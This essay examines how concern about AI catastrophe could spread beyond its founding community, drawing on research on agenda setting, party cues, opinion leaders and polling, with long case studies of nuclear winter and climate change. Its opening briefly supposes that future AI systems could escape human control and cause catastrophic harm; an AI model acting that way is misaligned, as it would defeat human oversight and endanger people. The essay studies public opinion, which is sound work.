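# Can Concern About AI Risk Spread Beyond the Community Where It Began?

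## How a worry about a risk moves from specialists to the public

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think future systems could escape human control and cause catastrophic harm, or even kill everyone. The worry took shape from about 2000 in a founding community of a few overlapping groups: online rationalists, who wrote about how to reason well; effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money; and a handful of academics. For years, the claim that AI might end humanity circulated among AI researchers and on effective-altruist forums but was hardly ever raised on the floor of the US Senate, as Lichtenberg noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). By autumn 2026, senators from both main US parties were talking about it.

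Long before AI came along, social scientists were studying how ideas and worries spread. They followed American voters through the 1940 presidential campaign, asked Dutch farmers where they got their ideas, and analyzed the alarm over a chemical dump at Love Canal in New York State. Their concepts apply fairly well to AI, as long as "spreading" is clearly defined.

### Five steps that people run together

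A person may have heard of a risk, believe it could happen, worry about it, or rank it above other issues, which pollsters call issue priority or salience. They may also act on it by voting, giving money, joining a protest or writing to a legislator. People who say that a concern "has gone mainstream" can mean any of these, and a campaign can achieve one without achieving the next.

People often hear about a new idea from one source and are convinced by another. *A Revision of the Two-step Flow of Communications Hypothesis* (van den Ban, 1964) reports interviews with 303 farmers in three Dutch communities. Three quarters of them named the mass media as their main source for learning that a new farming method existed. For deciding whether to adopt it, three quarters named personal contacts (other farmers, the local advisory officer and salesmen), and only eleven farmers relied mainly on the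 media.

The difference between belief and worry is easier to miss. Someone can accept that a catastrophe is possible without worrying about it, because it seems remote or because nothing can be done. Someone else can feel uneasy without holding any definite belief. Even careful writers confuse the two. Max Roser of Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems, cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, describes them as believing that there is such a risk. Most of them probably do, but the pollsters asked about concern, and it is easy to say you are "somewhat concerned" about almost any disaster a pollster mentions over the phone.

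People can also worry about a risk without making it a priority. A respondent asked about one issue at a time can express concern about AI, crime, rents and the climate, but ranking them requires a choice. The usual measure of priority is a question that the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans for decades, about the most important problem facing the country. A large majority can worry about AI while almost nobody gives it as the answer. Acting on a concern further requires time, an opportunity, and remembering to do it.

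### News coverage and the agenda

According to agenda setting, the best-known account of how priorities form, people learn how important an issue is from the amount and prominence of its news coverage, whatever they conclude about the issue itself. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the issues that most concerned them, and compared the answers with the news available to those voters. The voters' ranking of issues closely matched the ranking in the news. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies. Most of their comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's show a correlation of +0.50 or better, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

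A correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show which causes the other, since editors also cover what readers already care about. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, and groups of these outlets published articles on agreed subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. This is good evidence that coverage causes public discussion, but not that it changes which issues people consider most important.

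Coverage also has limits. The Clinton–Lewinsky scandal filled American news for months, McCombs notes, but did not persuade the public to judge the president's performance by it. He explains such failures by the "need for orientation", the idea that people take their agenda from the news when a topic seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. In one comparison, the correlation for television was +0.05 among people with a low need for orientation and +0.55 among people with a high need. There is plenty of uncertainty about AI catastrophe, but it is harder to make the topic seem relevant to people.

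If agenda setting is at work, AI should appear more often in answers to the "most important problem" question in the weeks after coverage increases, and less often when coverage declines. Coverage should also shape which aspect of AI comes to mind. A message may lead with AI ending humanity or escaping control (an extinction frame), or with harms that people can already see or picture, such as lost jobs, harm to children or higher power bills (an everyday-harm frame). Both frames put AI on the agenda, but they may well lead people to want different responses to it.

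### Leaders and acquaintances

Most voters lack the time to study most issues, so they rely on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about what people like them think. Researchers can rarely observe the effect of these cues outside the laboratory, because parties seldom reverse their positions on major issues. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) reports an exception in Denmark. The researchers were surveying the same Danes five times over 2010 and 2011 when major parties, including the prime minister's, suddenly proposed halving a widely used unemployment insurance programme and, later, abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. On both issues, supporters of the parties that switched moved about 15 percentage points toward the new position, compared with similar citizens whose party had not switched.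 Many of these supporters had opposed the cuts beforehand.

Party cues don't always have such a large effect. *Do voters follow?* describes a similar panel in Norway, around a 2014 government proposal to ban street begging, where the cues had modest effects. Voters did not automatically follow when their party changed its position on an issue that was already prominent. So 15 points is better read as an effect party leaders can have than as their typical effect.

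If people take their cues from elites, opinion on AI should move first among the followers of whoever spoke. When leaders of only one party take up the cause, the gap in concern between supporters of different parties should widen. When leaders on both sides give the same warning, concern can rise without that gap widening. This is one reason to consider who delivers a message separately from what it says.

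Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues at Columbia University found that other people swayed voters more than newspapers and radio did in the 1940 US presidential campaign. Elihu Katz, who later developed the idea with Lazarsfeld, describes the method in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (2015). Whenever a voter who had changed their mind mentioned somebody else's influence, the researchers interviewed both of them. The influential people came from every social class and followed the media more closely than the people they influenced. This pattern is called the two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to the people they know.

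Van den Ban's study of farmers complicates the two-step account, since both leaders and followers heard of new methods from the media and made up their minds through other people. Katz says that research has moved on from two steps to long chains and networks. He also passes on a warning, relevant to any tight-knit group, that friends may agree either because they persuaded each other or because they dropped those who disagreed. Personal contact still matters when people make a decision. Awareness of AI risk should then follow news coverage, while conviction should be concentrated among people who know someone already convinced. Van den Ban adds that people who badly need advice look for someone better informed, often of higher standing, but pick up views on less urgent matters from their equals. On this account, a small community that mostly talks to itself could get wide news coverage and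 still lack the outside acquaintances it needs to convince people.

### Shocks and cascades

Sometimes an issue gains attention suddenly. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem in front of people in government. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a definable place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn of at practically the same time. He writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will draw attention to a problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) review the record in *During Disaster* and find that many disasters mobilise few people. A single event tends not to be enough; experience with the problem has to accumulate.

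Public attention does not always change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings, where attention rises sharply but the law mostly stays the same because rival camps fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Despite its scale, COVID-19 fits the definition of a focusing event poorly, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it.

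A focusing event should appear in polls as a jump in concern at a known date, across groups that otherwise disagree, probably followed by a decline. Human extinction could not serve as a focusing event because nobody would be left to learn from it. But Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a danger, so an accident, a near miss or a dramatic warning could in principle serve as one.

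Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it, which leads more people to repeat it. This happens partly because people with little information of their own reasonably take other people's beliefs as evidence, and partly because some people say what they think others want to hear.

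Love Canal illustrates how the motives reinforce each other. Suppose two residents say that the neighbourhood is poisoned. A third has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid seeming callous. A fourth hears three worried neighbours, can't tell that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely afraid. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such chains "availability entrepreneurs". They think these campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to long-neglected problems, but sometimes do great harm.

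Lichtenberg points out, in discussing a widely read resignation from an AI company in September 2026, that a cascade will spread a true warning as readily as a mistaken one, so a warning's reach alone is not evidence that it is right or wrong. Kuran and Sunstein note that groups whose members deal mainly with each other may ignore a cascade outside and have a smaller one of their own. A critic could say this of the community where concern about AI risk began, and its defenders could answer with Kuran and Sunstein's next remark, that such a group's view of a risk may be closer to the truth than the view outside it.

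The signs of a cascade would be concern that grows faster than the evidence, similar earlier warnings that drew almost no attention, and people who sound more alarmed in public than in private. In practice these accounts overlap. A shocking event gets coverage, politicians comment on the coverage, and people discuss all of it with family and friends. Telling the causes apart requires good timing data, separate figures for different groups and, where possible, an experiment.

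### Polls and what they can show

A survey of about a thousand people can represent a whole country if it uses a probability sample, meaning that people are chosen at random. An opt-in panel accepts anyone who signs up, often for small payments, and its results can be badly wrong. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

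Even random samples differ slightly from the population, which is called sampling error. For a percentage near one half, the usual 95% margin is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That gives 1.7 points either way for a sample of 3,488 and 2.7 points for one of 1,320, the largest and smallest in Roser's comparison. Pollsters also weight their data to match the population, which widens the true margins somewhat. Changes between polls are less certain than single results. Between two polls of 1,400 people each, a shift of less than about 3.7 points could be chance. Results for subgroups are even less certain because they include fewer people. Larger samples reduce sampling error but don't correct for a skewed panel or a leading question.

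Question wording is the most common reason readers misinterpret surveys, which is why Roser compared five probability surveys from 2026. In June, Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. Gallup's question also had a middle option, and it too found 9% positive. But in a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 55% expected more harm.

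The gap between 9% and 34% almost certainly comes from differences in the questions, not from Quinnipiac reaching a more optimistic public. People choose a middle answer when one is offered, and many pick a side when it isn't. The middle option can't explain the whole gap, because the questions also ask about different things, and a person can expect good from AI and still feel more concerned than excited. A drop from the Quinnipiac figure to a later Pew figure would therefore reflect a change of questionnaire rather than a collapse in support. In all five surveys, more Americans are negative than positive about AI.

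Comparisons over time need the same care, even within one series. In Pew's data, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But the wording changed between the two surveys. The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition. Pew treats the results as one trend, and the change in wording is unlikely to explain such a large shift, though it could explain one of three or four points.

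### Experiments, and the distance from saying to doing

A poll can show that worried people support regulation, but not that the worry produced the support. To test for cause, researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average at the start and later differences come from the treatment or from chance. In a message test, researchers study persuasion by showing each group a different message, or none, and comparing the groups' later answers or actions. Sometimes a message backfires and moves people away from the view it was meant to encourage.

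*Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, by David Rand and Ben Tappin, describes a survey they ran with Adam Berinsky in September 2021. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, asking each person for views on 5 of 24 policy issues. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. Seeing the leader's position moved opinion toward it. The argument moved opinion away from it by about as much whether or not people had seen the leader's position, so party loyalty, at least in a survey, did not stop people from responding to opposing arguments.

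Effects like these fade. In *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, US adults saw party cues on five issues and answered again three days later, when the cues' influence had fallen to about half its initial size. An effect measured a minute after a message is therefore closer to an upper limit on the lasting effect than to a prediction of it.

They also need a way to measure how big an effect is. For yes-or-no answers, they can use percentage points. For answers on a scale, the common measure is *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.36 means the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 64% of the untreated group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A statistically significant effect isn't necessarily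 a large one, because even a tiny *d* can be significant in a very large sample.

The measure helps with a question that arises in nearly all research on public concern, which is whether people do what they say they will. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intention to do something. Intentions rose by a *d* of 0.66, while behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. Many messages, unlike these treatments, do not change people's intentions.

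*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a later review, traces most of the shortfall to "inclined abstainers", people who mean to act but forget, miss their chance, or find the task harder than it looked. Intentions also predict behaviour better when they rest on a person's own beliefs about what acting will achieve than when they rest on social pressure. If that holds for AI, people who voice concern mainly because everyone around them does will be less likely to attend a protest or a town meeting, even though polls count them the same as anyone else who voices concern.

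## Nuclear winter, 1982 to 1991

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from burning cities would darken the sky after a nuclear war and cool the ground across much of the world. A handful of atmospheric scientists developed it in 1982 and 1983, mostly with computer models, and then took it to the public. Their campaign is an early test of whether specialists can spread concern about something that has never happened.

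### From a model to a Sunday magazine

In a nuclear war, burning cities and oil stores would give off sooty black smoke that absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it and leaving the ground below darker and colder. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay for years. The severity of the cooling therefore depends mostly on how much burns, how much soot the fires produce and how high the soot rises. Nobody knew these numbers well in 1983, and researchers still disagree about them, as Scouras, Ice and Proper explain in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a history and literature review.

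Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, raised the problem of smoke from a nuclear war in 1982. They predicted famine and disease but did not estimate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the drop in a paper that scientists call TTAPS, after their initials. Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, a little over a third of the explosive power in the American and Soviet arsenals. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told a general audience that land temperatures away from the coasts would drop to −25°C and stay below freezing for months, even if the war came in summer. The team estimated almost as much cooling from a war of only 100 megatons, all of it over cities.

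That article appeared on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a supplement that more than 10 million Americans received with their Sunday newspaper. A two-day public conference opened in Washington the next day. The TTAPS paper did not appear in the journal *Science* until 23 December, so for almost eight weeks the public had the conclusion while most scientists could not read the paper. Almost 100 scientists had gone over the findings at a meeting in April, according to Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an article in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*. The publicity also began in April, when the conference organisers hired a public relations agency, according to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

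Sagan was the obvious messenger. The television series *Cosmos* had made him a household name, and according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he thought science alone would not reach officials who believed a nuclear war was winnable. The team also had a more practical reason to rely on him, because three members worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan talked the director round. He had contributed rather little to the science in the paper, but the public came to associate nuclear winter with him alone.

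### A fear that was already there

The mass anti-nuclear feeling of the early 1980s began too early for nuclear winter to explain it. In the United States it centred on the nuclear freeze, a proposal that both superpowers stop adding to their arsenals. The freeze movement peaked in 1982, with an enormous rally in New York in June and ballot measures in several states that autumn. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of nuclear winter by then. Large crowds also marched in Europe in autumn 1983, but their more immediate grievance was that the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany.

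Polls show that Americans' fear of nuclear war had little room to grow. Belief in the danger and support for a freeze were already high, but few people made the issue a priority or acted on it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. In the 1950s, about 40% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by 1983 about 70% did. Support for a mutual freeze stood at 77%, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. People asked to describe a nuclear war talked about total ruin. Yet most of them seldom thought about it, and almost none wrote to a politician, gave money or signed a petition.

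Nuclear winter changed expectations about who would suffer in a nuclear war and what a country could gain by attacking. Smoke would drift across the Equator, so countries that had nothing to do with the war would go hungry too. An attacker who destroyed every enemy missile on the ground might still starve. Sagan said in a lecture at Harvard, which The Harvard Crimson reported in February 1984, that "the attacked nation need not lift a finger". A colder and darker aftermath added little to the fears of people who already expected to die on the first day, so the argument was more relevant to strategists and legislators, who gave it the most serious hearing.

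### What *The Day After* changed

Three weeks after the *Parade* article, on 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City. More than 80 million Americans watched. Sagan took part in the televised discussion that followed, alongside Henry Kissinger and others. The film was about nuclear war in general, so reactions to it can't show the effect of warnings about nuclear winter alone, but social scientists studied it far more closely than they did Sagan's article.

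Studies of the film found almost no change in what people wanted the government to do. Fiske cites fourteen papers, none of which found an effect on policy preferences. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the interviews took place minutes to months after the broadcast. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys, conducted before and after the film on the evening it aired. It reports that views on armaments and nuclear war did not change, and that the one surprise was a rally towards President Reagan, the opposite of what anyone hoping the film would turn viewers against his arms build-up had wanted.

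People did think about nuclear war more after the film, but the effect faded within several weeks. They also became more pessimistic about the availability of food, shelter and medical care after an attack. Some called a free anti-nuclear telephone line, mostly to ask for information, but the White House and Congress did not receive a large number of letters.

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and went back to the same people afterwards. Many of the changes showed up in people who had not watched, which suggests that the weeks of publicity and argument caused much of the change. Without a group that had escaped the publicity, though, they couldn't rule out the effect of other news from that tense autumn. Respondents were more likely to say they would do something against nuclear war, especially if they had seen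 the film, but they also felt less able to make a difference. The earlier studies in Fiske's review had found no change in that feeling, so the evidence is mixed. If the drop was real, it matters because anti-nuclear activists held mostly the same opinions as other Americans but thought about the subject often and believed they could help prevent a war. The film may have led people to think about nuclear war more often while weakening their belief that they could help prevent it.

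Reagan also watched the film, at Camp David a month before it aired, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts it among the events of that autumn that led Reagan to reverse his policy toward the Soviet Union. The film may have contributed, but a diary entry about his mood is rather weak evidence of what caused the policy change. Soviet leaders had just mistaken a NATO exercise for possible preparations for war, which could also explain it.

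### The threshold and the backlash

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. In the same article, he proposed "a very rough threshold" for severe cooling, at a few hundred explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at ground level. He put it more bluntly in *Parade*, writing that the threshold "is very low". Based on this threshold, he wanted the superpowers, which owned close to 50,000 nuclear weapons, to cut their arsenals until a climatic catastrophe was impossible. Scouras and colleagues report that level as between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

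This tied a sweeping demand to one of the weakest parts of the work. The TTAPS model simulated smoke moving up and down in a single column of air, with no winds to carry it sideways. Sagan acknowledged that a fuller model might reduce the cooling by about 30%, but he left the correction out to provide "a small margin of safety". A safety engineer would approve of that choice, but a sceptic who already disliked the disarmament proposal could reasonably ask which other choices had been made for the same reason.

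Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist who championed Reagan's plan for a missile shield, called Sagan a "propagandizer". But as Ross notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Teller never directly denied that the climate might cool. He argued that nobody could know. Other critics were harder to dismiss as hawks. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post by a long-standing opponent of the theory, collects their remarks, including the physicist Richard Feynman's doubt that "these guys know what they're talking about". Al Gore thought the hypothesis was too uncertain to justify changing nuclear strategy.

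The most damaging criticism came from climate modellers who took the idea seriously. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) used a three-dimensional model and argued that the likely result was closer to a nuclear autumn, with the apocalyptic outcomes very improbable. Even this milder cooling could cause famine, since by Sagan's own account a drop of just 1°C would nearly wipe out wheat growing in Canada. But Sagan had given the public a picture of a frozen planet, and once that picture looked wrong, it was easy to conclude that the whole theory was wrong. Improved models in the early 1990s again produced dramatic cooling, of 10 to 20°C over land, but by then few people were paying attention.

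Politicians fitted nuclear winter into what they already believed. Reagan used it to argue for the missile shield, and Soviet officials used it to argue that Washington should accept their arms control proposals. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the findings strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States could not relax its deterrent. Fiske describes the same pattern among television viewers, whose existing leanings grew stronger when an issue was on their minds.

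Much of the hostility was personal. Some scientists resented Sagan for using his fame politically, and the conservative columnist William F. Buckley called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me".

Sagan then made a forecast the critics could check. Early in 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces seemed likely to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. When the first wells burned on 22 January, Sagan told the ABC programme *Nightline* that the effects would be "very similar" to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America. He said South Asia was at particular risk, according to the remarks reprinted in *Discover* (1992). A week later he argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate the nuclear winter theory. Hundreds of wells burned for months. The smoke darkened the Gulf,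 but little reached the stratosphere, and the wider cooling did not occur. The *Dallas Morning News*, in *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), wrote that Sagan had been "burned" by the fires.

A firestorm in a burning city can drive smoke far higher than scattered oil well fires do, so the failed prediction was weaker evidence against nuclear winter than the headlines implied. But Sagan himself had offered the oil fires as a demonstration.

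### Whether early publicity helped

The publicity probably sped up Washington's response, though by less than it first appears. Congress had already held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, who had no public relations agency, and the government was already paying for research on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. Congress became more active after the *Parade* article. Sagan and other scientists testified repeatedly in 1984 and 1985. Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the theory, asked for the assessment to be redone, and required the administration to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union.

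It is much less clear whether any of this changed nuclear policy. *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits Sagan with changing the debate about whether a nuclear war was winnable. In 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence. But Scouras and colleagues reviewed the policy record and found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions. Their conclusion is safer than relying on Gorbachev's remark, because he wanted an arms deal and had reason to praise a famous American scientist who wanted one too.

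There are two accounts of what went wrong. *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (Badash 2009), the fullest history of the episode, treats it partly as a lesson about the trouble scientists invite when they go public with worst cases. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, historians of science quoted in Smithsonian magazine, blame the missile shield's supporters, who attacked Sagan first and then science in general. Some of those supporters founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, and the institute later used similar tactics against climate science. The accounts are compatible. Teller and the Marshall Institute would have fought nuclear winter however carefully scientists had presented it, because it undercut a programme they cared about. But they were not responsible for the eight-week gap before publication, the confident claim about a low threshold or the Kuwait forecast, and Thompson and Schneider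 were not lobbying for the missile shield.

The loss of interest is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Scouras and colleagues attribute it mainly to the end of the Cold War, along with impractical policy proposals, persistent uncertainties and the mixing of science with politics. But by their own count, research had fallen to one or two papers a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Improving relations may already have contributed by then, but much of the decline came while both arsenals were still enormous. On balance, early publicity brought nuclear winter a few years of official attention that a journal article alone probably would not have, but it also made the theory's reputation depend on Sagan's and on its most extreme numbers.

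### What lasted

Research stopped almost entirely in 1994 and resumed in 2007, when a group that included Toon modelled a war between India and Pakistan and estimated that it would cool the world by about 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by a tenth. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, ran a similar war through the same climate model as one of the later studies and found no nuclear winter. The two teams had made different assumptions about how much there was to burn and whether a firestorm would form, and so about how high the smoke would rise. This has been the central uncertainty since 1983. A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, got a result between the two.

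Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to resolve this dispute. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published in June 2025, describes four scenarios for others to model, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and lists what is unknown at each step from explosion to famine. The committee did no modelling of its own. According to Ross, there is agreement that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but studies conflict on whether the soot would get there. Ross also points out that university and civilian scientists are mostly on one side of the disagreement and the weapons laboratories on the other, much as in the 1980s.

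The public has largely forgotten nuclear winter. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), by Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports a January 2023 survey of 3,000 people from an opt-in online panel, half in Britain and half in the United States. Among those who answered questions about nuclear winter, only 5.4% in Britain and 9.1% in the United States said they knew a lot about it from the 1980s, when Sagan publicized it. Even fewer, 3.2% and 7.5%, said they had learned a lot from recent media coverage.

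Ingram also had half the people in each country spend a minute looking at two infographics about nuclear winter and the deaths it might cause. Everyone then read mock news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how far they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia. Support for the strike was lower among those who had seen the infographics, at 17.5% compared with 21.1% in the United States and 18.0% compared with 20.9% in Britain.

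Ingram describes the results as statistically significant. That is true for the two countries combined, where support for a strike fell from 21.0% to 17.7%. It isn't true for either country alone, because with 750 people in each group the gap would have to be about four points. The report highlights a larger fall among American Democrats, from 24.6% to 15.8%, which accounts for the whole American effect. Among all other Americans in the survey, 62 of those who hadn't seen the infographics supported a strike, compared with 65 of those who had.

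A minute's reading probably makes some people warier of nuclear retaliation, at least for the next few minutes. The experiment can't show that the climate effects caused this, since the same people had also just estimated how many would die from blast, radiation and starvation. Ingram also didn't test whether the effect lasted.

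## Climate change, 1988 to the present

Nuclear winter dropped out of public debate within a decade, but climate change has stayed in it for almost forty years, long enough for a warning from scientists to become an issue that divides political parties. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which traps heat that would otherwise escape into space. By the late 1970s, expert panels were telling the US government to expect warming, but few people outside the field paid much attention.

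### From a Senate hearing to a party quarrel

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not a natural variation. The testimony made front pages, and some of Hansen's colleagues complained that he had claimed more than the data supported. Sagan had faced the same complaint, but climate science never came to depend on one man's reputation. Later in 1988, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which hundreds of scientists review the research every few years.

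In 1988, climate change was not yet identified with either US party. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 1992 he signed the first United Nations climate treaty. In the late 1990s, Gallup still found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Just under half of each group thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

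By then opponents had organised. Oil, coal and car companies had joined the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group founded in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions, and the George C. Marshall Institute had moved from defending Reagan's missile shield to disputing climate science. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, both Democrats, still spent that autumn arguing for a treaty. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this campaign and found that overall public opinion hardly changed, while strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

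Gore returned to the subject in 2006 with the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters. The film probably explains only part of the rise, because Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 and the IPCC published a major report in 2007. The fall came during a deep recession.

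Democrats and Republicans moved apart over the same years. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats polled by Gallup said the effects of warming had begun, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. The share of all Americans who thought concern about warming was exaggerated grew from 31% in 1997 to 48% in 2010, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*. Some Republican leaders, including John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential candidate, still wanted action. But in 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions, and a year later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who favoured a carbon tax, lost his primary.

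In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a Swedish 15-year-old, began skipping school to protest outside her country's parliament. In September 2019 several million people around the world joined the strikes that followed. Marc Fabel and other economists found that in Germany the Green Party gained more votes in places where more young people had taken part. An effect is harder to see in the United States, where the share of people who believed that global warming was happening rose from 57% in 2010 to 73% in 2020, but mostly before the strikes.

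In the United States, Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to consider climate change a priority. *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*, published by the science news site Scimex, reports that 83% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. Fewer people in both parties called climate change a top concern. In a Pew survey of 13,749 adults in April 2021, 49% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans did so, counting people who leaned towards each party, according to The Journalist's Resource. When Pew asked Americans in January 2023 what the president and Congress should treat as a top priority, 37% named climate change, placing it 17th of 21 issues. When Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, only a few percent mention the climate or the environment. Belief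 in climate change has spread widely since 1988, but the view that it should be a priority has spread much less, and mostly among Democrats.

### What moved concern up and down

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain the swings in public concern between 2002 and 2010. Because many of the 74 surveys they used worded their questions differently, they tracked how the answers to each repeated question changed over time and combined those changes into a quarterly index. They then compared the index with five possible influences: extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, news coverage, cues from political leaders, and campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides.

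Political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements calling for action, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. News coverage also mattered, but it largely followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and Brulle and colleagues write that giving the public more scientific information had a minimal effect. In a later summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics who write for policymakers, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that education alone was unlikely to raise concern and that communication had to be part of a wider political strategy.

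This is useful evidence, but nine years contain only 36 quarters, a small sample for separating five influences that often move together. Politicians also speak up more when they think voters care, so some of the influence probably ran from the public to Congress. And a national index can miss a flood's effect on opinion in the town it hits.

A single index also can't show whether the two parties' supporters responded in opposite ways. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked at Republicans separately. They measured scepticism about climate change using nearly 200 polls, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986, and used software to find party cues in news coverage. Scepticism moved with these cues, most of all with those from Democrats. They interpret this as a backlash, in which Republicans heard Democrats call for action and learned that climate action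 was the other side's cause. To test whether cues could cause such a shift, they ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results were consistent with the polling evidence.

Inglis has described a similar experience. He told The Christian Science Monitor that when he entered Congress in the 1990s, he knew nothing about climate change except that Gore wanted action, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". He changed his mind after visiting Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with a congressional science committee.

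Brulle and colleagues found that Democratic statements raised concern, while Merkley and Stecula link Democratic cues to greater scepticism. The two teams studied different years, and the first measured worry while the second measured doubt. The findings can't be fully reconciled by supposing that the same speeches could have worried Democrats and put Republicans off, because Merkley and Stecula report the link to scepticism in the public as a whole as well as among Republicans.

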